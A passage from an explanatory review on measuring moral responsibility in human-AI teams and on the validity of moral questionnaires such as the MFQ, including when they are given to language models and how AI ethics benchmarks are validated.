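The less autonomous agent handed decisions above 3.5 to the participant, while the more autonomous agent handed over only those above 5.0. Overall, the less autonomous agent gave participants 71% of the decisions, and the more autonomous agent gave them 19%.

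Participants overrode the more autonomous agent's allocations more often and trusted its morality slightly less. When the agents explained the possible consequences of a decision, participants took back more decisions from them. Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people prefer to be more involved and that explaining consequences leads them to take on more moral responsibility.

The evidence that people generally prefer the less autonomous agent is modest. Only 38 of the 72 participants noticed the difference between the agents, and 22 of them preferred the less autonomous one. Taking a decision back is also not the same as accepting responsibility for it. In interviews, some participants said they took decisions back because they wanted human control, while others doubted the agent's abilities. In an earlier survey, people became uncomfortable with an agent deciding once a decision's sensitivity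 reached 4.2. When the more autonomous agent kept decisions at or above that level, participants took back only 27% of them.

Verhagen and colleagues also measured responsibility directly by asking participants to rate separately, from 1 to 7, how morally responsible they held themselves and the agent. They then averaged the two ratings, which creates the opposite problem to that of the shared slider.

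| Participant's view | Own rating | Agent's rating | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am fully responsible | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| The agent is fully responsible | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| We are both partly responsible | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The slider records only how people divide responsibility, and the average of the two ratings records only the total. The average also contributes to a score for meaningful human control, which is high only when all its parts are high. A participant who takes full responsibility and assigns the agent none would score only half the maximum on this part. To score the maximum, she would have to hold the agent fully responsible too, although Verhagen and colleagues want humans to remain accountable. This flaw probably had a limited effect on their results, because the responsibility rating determined the final score in only 12% of cases. Reporting the two ratings separately would avoid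 the problem.

### What responsibility requires

Ratings show whom people consider responsible, but not whether those judgements are correct. In a chapter on military human-AI teams, Devitt (2022) sets out the conditions for someone to be morally blameworthy for a harm. The person must have caused the harm or contributed significantly to it, and must have been at fault, for example by ignoring a foreseeable risk. They must also have understood the situation, been able to intervene, and been free to decide.

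Devitt proposes adding questions about responsibility to an established interview method for studying how people make decisions. Researchers could also check several of the conditions without relying on self-reports.

| Condition | Question for the loan officer | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the harm | Would the refusal have happened without you? | Process the same application without her |
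| Understanding | What did you know about how the system chose applicants? | Test her on the information available to her |
| Ability to intervene | Could you have stopped the refusal? | See whether the override worked and how much time she had |
| Freedom to decide | What would have happened if you had overruled the system? | Check whether the bank penalises officers who do so |

Existing studies cover parts of this list. Faas and colleagues asked participants how much they had caused the crash and how well they had understood the situation, while Verhagen and colleagues tested participants' knowledge and recorded their actions. Studies of observers also need a separate question about causation. According to *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense, so the public's view of what caused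 a harm may resemble a court's.

The conditions also help researchers recognise a moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for a system's failure although she had little control over it. The term compares her to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Devitt warns that society may punish military operators for such failures while the people who build and deploy the systems escape accountability.

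The lending experiments do not show that the officer is a moral crumple zone, because participants never learned how much control she had. To test this, researchers could tell one group that she could overrule the system and another that the bank had disabled the override. If both groups blamed her equally, the second group would be ignoring her lack of control. The researchers should also ask how much participants blame the managers who disabled the override, since participants may blame the officer less when they can blame someone else.

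### Imagining a team and working in one

These studies differ in how realistic the teamwork was. In the experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues, participants read a short description but did not process any loans. Participants in the drone and firefighting experiments performed tasks, but nobody could get hurt. Hüholt and Szech used real money, though participants who delegated did not work with the AI or learn what it chose. According to *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisors in military ethics, most earlier research relied on short interactions and dilemmas with only two options, while real decisions often allow for compromise.

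Imagined teams let researchers change one detail at a time. They work well for studying observers, because observers often know about a mistake only from a report. They work less well for studying how responsible people feel, because someone who imagines approving a loan has not spent months watching the system make correct decisions and does not risk losing their job.

The lending and drone results can be consistent because the experiments made different comparisons. People took a larger share of responsibility in the imagined lending teams when working with an AI than with a human colleague, while the cadets in the drone experiments felt less responsible with an AI than with no support. Suppose an officer would rate her responsibility at 90 when working alone, 60 with an AI and 50 with a colleague. Working with an AI would then lower her rating compared with working alone, but raise it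 compared with working with a colleague.

A better study would randomly assign people to work alone, with a colleague or with an AI for several weeks on real applications for small grants. The researchers could record how often participants followed bad advice and how often they handed over decisions. After a mistake, participants would rate themselves and any teammate separately, and other people who had read the case file would answer the same questions. The researchers would need to catch mistakes before they affected applicants, so even this study could not show how an officer feels after someone loses their home because of her decision.

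## Testing whether a moral measure is valid

Separate ratings of the officer and her teammate would avoid the faults of a shared slider, but they could still measure sympathy for the officer more than judgements of responsibility. Researchers can check a measure's construct validity in five steps.

| Check | What researchers do | What failure looks like in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Compare the items with a definition of the construct | People raise considerations that no item mentions, or items meant to go together split into separate groups |
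| Agreement among items | Correlate the items with one another | People who score high on one item score no higher than others on the rest |
| Related and unrelated measures | Correlate the scores with other measures | The scores correlate weakly with a measure of the same construct, or just as strongly with a measure of a different one |
| Groups and agents | Fit the same statistical model to each group | An item tracks the construct in one group but not in another, or people with the same view answer it differently |
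| Behaviour | Compare the scores with what people do | High and low scorers act alike |

The third check is whether a measure correlates with other measures of the same or a related construct (convergent validity) and correlates less with measures of different constructs (discriminant validity).

### The Moral Foundations Questionnaire

Moral foundations theory, which Haidt helped develop, holds that people everywhere share a few basic kinds of moral intuition and that each culture builds its own morality on them. The theory originally listed five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In 2011, Jesse Graham, Haidt and colleagues published the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) to measure how much each one matters to a person.

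The MFQ has 30 scored items, six for each foundation. For half of them, respondents rate how relevant something is to their moral decisions, such as "whether or not someone cared for someone weak or vulnerable". For the other half, they rate how much they agree with statements such as "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn". Respondents answer on a six-point scale, and researchers add up or average the six answers for each foundation. A short version, the MFQ20, has four items per foundation.

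### Whether the items cover the construct

*Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women* gives "It can never be right to kill a human being" as an example of a care item. Someone who supports euthanasia out of compassion would disagree with it and get a lower care score, because the item measures belief in an absolute rule as well as concern for suffering. A researcher can notice this problem just by reading the item.

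Fairness had a different problem, because two people can both care about it but mean different things. One may think that everyone should get the same, and the other that people should get what they have earned, so they could disagree about a bank that ranks applicants by repayment history. *Morality beyond the WEIRD* (Atari et al., 2023) used data from 25 populations to develop a revised questionnaire, the MFQ-2, which replaces fairness with equality and proportionality. Respondents rate how well each of its 36 statements describes them.

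Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, analysed MFQ answers from 11,496 people and found that seven foundations fitted the data better than five. For example, loyalty to one's clan separated from loyalty to one's country, which could matter in a study of military AI. But this kind of analysis only regroups the existing items, so it cannot show that a topic is missing. Researchers have also proposed liberty, honour and ownership as foundations.

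### Whether the items agree

In *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, De Buck and Pauwels (2023) gave the Dutch MFQ20 to 1,496 Belgian students. Alpha ranged from .41 for fairness to .53 for authority, well below the .70 that researchers usually want. They also cite a review of 530 MFQ studies in which the average alpha was below .70 for four of the five foundations.

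Alphas vary a great deal between samples, so researchers should report alpha for their own participants instead of citing an earlier study. In *Latent Profile Analysis of Moral Foundations*, the alphas for the 30-item version ranged from .78 to .91. The MFQ-2 tends to do better than the original. *The immorality of too much money* reports alphas of .68 to .86 in Argentina and .68 to .88 in Belgium, with purity lowest or joint lowest in both countries.

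A scale with good items can still have a low alpha. Graham and colleagues chose varied items to cover each foundation broadly. They could have raised alpha by asking about cruelty to animals in six slightly different ways, but that would have measured care poorly. Alpha also doesn't show whether people would give the same answers a month later. Researchers have to ask them again to find out.

### What unreliable scales do to a correlation

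Even if low reliability has a good explanation, it makes real relationships look weaker:

*observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)*

Suppose people's concern for fairness has a true correlation of 0.5 with their support for human review of loan refusals. If the two scales have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, the researcher will on average observe:

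*0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.7) = 0.5 × 0.648 ≈ 0.32*

The researcher would conclude that concern for fairness accounts for about 10% of the variation in support, when the true figure is 25%. She would also need about 73 participants, instead of 29, for an 80% chance of detecting the relationship.

Differences in reliability can also create false differences between groups. If the fairness scale had a reliability of 0.8 in one country and 0.4 in another, the same true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.37 in the first and 0.26 in the second. A researcher could easily mistake that gap for a cultural difference.

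Researchers can use the formula in reverse to estimate a true correlation. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) reports answers from 1,282 Norwegians. Care and fairness correlated at .61, and their alphas were .62 and .64:

*0.61 ÷ √(0.62 × 0.64) ≈ 0.97*

The correlation of 0.97 between the care and fairness scales, corrected for unreliability using alpha, suggests that they measured almost the same thing in this sample, which is a failure of discriminant validity. Alpha can understate the reliability of varied items, so the true correlation may be lower. Still, these scores can't support a claim that a policy appeals to people's sense of care but not to their sense of fairness.

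### Comparing two measures of the same foundations

De Buck and Pauwels also gave their students the Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale, which asks how much money people would want for doing something wrong, such as kicking a dog in the head. The answers range from doing it for free to refusing any amount. They had to combine the foundations into three groups because the statistical model with five did not produce a solution for the MFQ20. The table shows the correlations between the two questionnaires.

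| MFQ20 | Sacredness: care and fairness | Sacredness: loyalty and authority | Sacredness: purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care and fairness | .40 | .21 | .26 |
| Loyalty and authority | Not significant | .32 | .31 |
| Purity | .23 | .34 | .50 |

Care and fairness on the MFQ20 correlated most strongly with care and fairness on the other scale, and purity with purity, as they should. But loyalty and authority on the MFQ20 correlated almost as strongly with purity on the other scale (.31) as with their own counterpart (.32).

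Within the MFQ20, care and fairness together correlated .69 with purity. Answers about different foundations in one questionnaire were therefore more alike than answers about the same foundation in two questionnaires. The analysis allowed for measurement error, so low reliability doesn't explain this. The format of the questions probably contributed. For example, someone who would refuse money for any wrongdoing scores high on every part of the Sacredness Scale, whatever they think of purity.

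### Whether a measure works the same way in different groups

A measure has measurement invariance if it works the same way in different groups or for different kinds of agent. Researchers test this in steps, and each step the measure passes allows a further comparison.

| Level | What must be the same in each group | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong together | The general structure of people's answers |
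| Weak, or metric | How strongly each item is linked to its foundation | Correlations with the foundation |
| Strong, or scalar | The answers that people with the same level of concern give | Average scores |

One authority item states that men and women have different roles to play in society. Suppose people in two countries respect authority equally, but those in one country reject traditional gender roles and rate this item 2 points lower. Their average over the six authority items would be 0.33 points lower, and a researcher who had not tested for strong invariance would report that people in that country respect authority less.

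When De Buck and Pauwels compared women and men, the MFQ20 failed the test of weak invariance (p < .001). They conclude that researchers should stop using it. The failure is a little hard to interpret, because the model already fitted badly in both groups and some measures of fit improved slightly when they required the links to be equal across groups. The Sacredness Scale passed the weak test but failed the strong one, so the study doesn't support comparing women's and men's average scores on either questionnaire. Other studies have found weak invariance between women and men for the 30-item version of the MFQ.

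The evidence across countries is also mixed. De Buck and Pauwels report that Iurino and Saucier could not reproduce the five foundations with the MFQ20 in 27 countries. In *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* (2019), Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz found that the five-foundation model fitted data from 30 societies well. But the links between items and foundations differed between Western and non-Western samples, so the finding of stability applies to which items belong together and does not justify comparing average scores.

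The MFQ-2 has done better across countries, according to *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, though much of that evidence comes from the team that developed it. In *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*, Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026) published their pass marks before collecting any data, so that they cannot lower them once they know the results. For example, each scale must have a reliability of at least .70. They also plan to exclude anyone who fails a task designed to detect AI agents, because an AI agent's answers would not be evidence of Germans' moral views.

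### Asking the same questions about AI

Researchers who want to know what people expect of machines may replace "someone" in an MFQ item with "an AI system". Changing only the agent can still change the item's meaning.

| Original topic | Version about AI | What else could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether someone cared for a vulnerable person | Whether an AI system cared for a vulnerable person | Doubt that a machine can care |
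| Whether killing can ever be right | Whether an AI system may ever kill | Fear that it will choose the wrong target |
| Loyalty to one's family | An AI system's loyalty | Uncertainty about whether it should be loyal to its user, owner or developer |

If people rate loyalty as less important for AI, they may hold machines to a different standard or not understand the question. Evidence about the original MFQ cannot settle this, because its items are different. Researchers should randomly assign people to the human or AI version and test the two versions for invariance before comparing averages. They should also randomise what comes before the questionnaire, because Chen and Xie found that the extra weight people gave to purity for AI depended on which agent they had just judged.

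Giving the same people both the human and the machine version would save money, but it encourages them to contrast the two. A researcher could start cheaply by interviewing a few people about what "loyal" means for an AI system. If half of them think of loyalty to the user and half think of loyalty to the company, the researcher needs two items.

### Whether scores predict behaviour

A measure can pass all the previous checks and still be only weakly related to conduct. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* examines everyday life and uses the MFQ in two of its three studies. As its title indicates, people's general moral values predicted their behavior poorly.

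This may be partly because a single act is an unreliable measure of a person. Suppose concern for care has a true correlation of 0.5 with a general tendency to help others. If the care scale has a reliability of 0.6 and one helpful act has a reliability of 0.2, the observed correlation will be about 0.17. Averaging ten such acts would raise their reliability to about 0.71 and the observed correlation to about 0.33. Researchers should therefore record several acts before concluding that a moral scale does not predict behaviour.

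Whether this failure matters also depends on the purpose of the study. A researcher needs to predict conduct when selecting loan officers who will challenge a discriminatory system, but not when finding out which rules the public would accept.

### Scoring people's reasons

The psychologist James Rest developed the Defining Issues Test in the 1970s. Participants read several dilemmas, including the one about Heinz and the drug, and decide what the character should do. They then rate 12 considerations for each dilemma and rank the four most important, which earn 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. The best-known score is the share of these points that go to considerations from Kohlberg's stages 5 and 6. Someone whose first and third choices for the Heinz dilemma come from those stages gets 6 of its 10 points, whatever they decided Heinz should do.

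The Defining Issues Test score depends on the deliberation assumption, because it treats the considerations people select as evidence of how they reason. On Haidt's account, they may have chosen those considerations to justify an intuition. The test also counts some reasons as more advanced than others, while the MFQ only records which concerns matter to a person. Someone who puts loyalty to family first could score high on loyalty in the MFQ and low on the Defining Issues Test. A low correlation between the two scores would therefore not show that either measure is invalid.

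The MFQ partly relies on the deliberation assumption. Although it comes from a theory of intuition, half of its original items ask people what they consider when making moral decisions, which they may not know.

The Defining Issues Test has a problem with discriminant validity. Emler and colleagues found in 1983 that conservative students could raise their scores by answering as a left-wing radical would. This suggests that the test partly measures political outlook.

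### Giving human questionnaires to language models

Researchers also give the MFQ to language models and interpret the scores as measures of the models' values. *The Ethics Engine* (2025) defends this use of human questionnaires, arguing that people and models have learned to use the same language and concepts.

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) and two questionnaires about sexism and racism. Rephrasing the items changed most models' answers no more than it changed the answers of 150 Americans. Reversing the order of the answer options, which hardly affects people, had a much larger effect on the models. In the worst case, a model kept only 19% of its answers to the sexism questionnaire.

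Scores on different questionnaires correlated roughly as they do in people. For example, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (correlation of 0.47). This is weak evidence of convergent validity, because with only 17 models the correlation narrowly misses statistical significance.

The researchers then compared the scores with the models' behaviour. They asked the models to write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and give advice on 227 moral dilemmas. Questionnaire scores had weak positive or negative correlations with behaviour for all three constructs. Some models with low sexism scores wrote more stereotyped letters than models with high scores.

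Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement about women may trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. This would also explain why the questionnaires agreed, since a model that has learned to reject offensive statements will reject them in either questionnaire. Convergent validity is therefore weak evidence that a measure is valid when all the measures share a format.

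The measure of moral behaviour also had faults. In one dilemma, a friend refuses to wash, and the researchers counted advice to confront her as support for purity, but a model could give that advice because it favours honesty. In another, they counted sparing a dog that had bitten a child as contrary to care, though many people would call it caring. Coding decisions like these may explain some of the mismatch between scores and advice.

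Researchers also can't simply repeat the statistical checks they use for people. Cronbach's alpha and factor analysis depend on differences between individuals, and it isn't clear what would count as a sample of individual models. A researcher could run one model 1,000 times or assign it 1,000 personalities, but the differences would come from randomness in its outputs or from the personalities she wrote.

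The MFQ is also freely available online, so its items and research about them may be in models' training data. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) studies this problem. Rephrasing the items, as Jung and colleagues did in their experiment, reduces the risk of memorised answers, but a model could still recognise the questionnaire. Newer models may give steadier answers than the ones in that experiment. That would make the scores more reliable, but researchers would still have to show that the scores predict behaviour.

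### What reviews of benchmarks found

AI benchmarks often lack the kind of evidence that psychologists have collected about the MFQ. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced a language-model benchmark, selected from 46,114 papers from six leading conferences. Twenty-nine experts recorded how each paper defined what it was measuring, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its claims.

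| What the papers did | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Used a definition that is contested, among papers that gave one | 47.8% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with a similar benchmark | 35.2% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

These figures are approximate because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately. The 53.4% also comes from a lenient count, which includes papers that only argued that their design was realistic. Moral benchmarks probably need this evidence more than most, because people disagree about what "ethical" means. Without estimates of uncertainty, readers also can't tell whether a model's two-point lead on such a benchmark is more than chance.

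Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested convergent and discriminant validity directly in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what they were supposed to measure, such as reasoning, bias or ethics. They excluded four benchmarks that barely separated the best models from the average ones, and four that mostly reflected whether models followed the answer format. For every pair of the remaining 48, they calculated how similarly the two benchmarks ranked the models.

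Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. The two ethics benchmarks, ETHICS and MoralChoice, agreed less with each other than with benchmarks of general capability. In an analysis of individual answers, a single underlying ability predicted answers to an ethics and a capability benchmark about as well as answers to two capability benchmarks. A model may therefore get a higher ethics score because it reads more carefully or follows instructions better.

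Two benchmarks are too few to support a general conclusion about ethics tests, and the results of these two might not agree even if both were valid. ETHICS scores answers against reference labels. For MoralChoice, the researchers used only the ambiguous cases and scored how likely a model was to choose a particular action. Desai and colleagues also warn that safety concepts can have several parts, so a weak correlation does not necessarily mean that a benchmark is badly made.

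The format of a benchmark also affected the rankings. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as well as a shared concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When the researchers sorted formats into only two groups, those graded by a language model and all others, a shared concept no longer predicted similar rankings. They did not run this analysis on ethics benchmarks, but the MFQ20 and the Sacredness Scale showed a similar pattern in people.

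A bank testing its lending system could allow for both problems by presenting the same moral cases as multiple-choice and as open questions, and by adding factual questions about each file. If a new version of the system improves equally on the moral and factual questions, the bank has evidence that it reads the files better, but not that its moral judgement is better. If it improves only on the multiple-choice cases, even the evidence of better reading is doubtful.

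Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) argue in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* that researchers who use language models as tools also need to validate them on their own task, whatever the models' benchmark scores. For example, someone who uses a model to sort participants' explanations of blame should have people sort a sample of them too.

### A checklist for judging a published study

1. **Which construct and which version of the measure did the researchers use?** *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) lists liberty among the six foundations of the MFQ-2 and keeps fairness as one foundation, but the MFQ-2 has equality and proportionality instead, and no liberty scale.
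2. **Could someone give the same answer for an unrelated reason?** Readers need the exact items to tell.
3. **How reliable was each scale in this sample?** If reliability was low, a weak correlation may hide a strong relationship.
4. **Did the scores agree with a measure in a different format, and differ from the construct most likely to be confused with this one?**
5. **If the study compares averages, did the researchers test for strong invariance between those groups or agents?**
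6. **If the study makes claims about conduct, did anyone observe more than one act?**
7. **If language models answered the questions, did the researchers reverse the answer options, check for general ability, and compare the scores with performance on a realistic task?**
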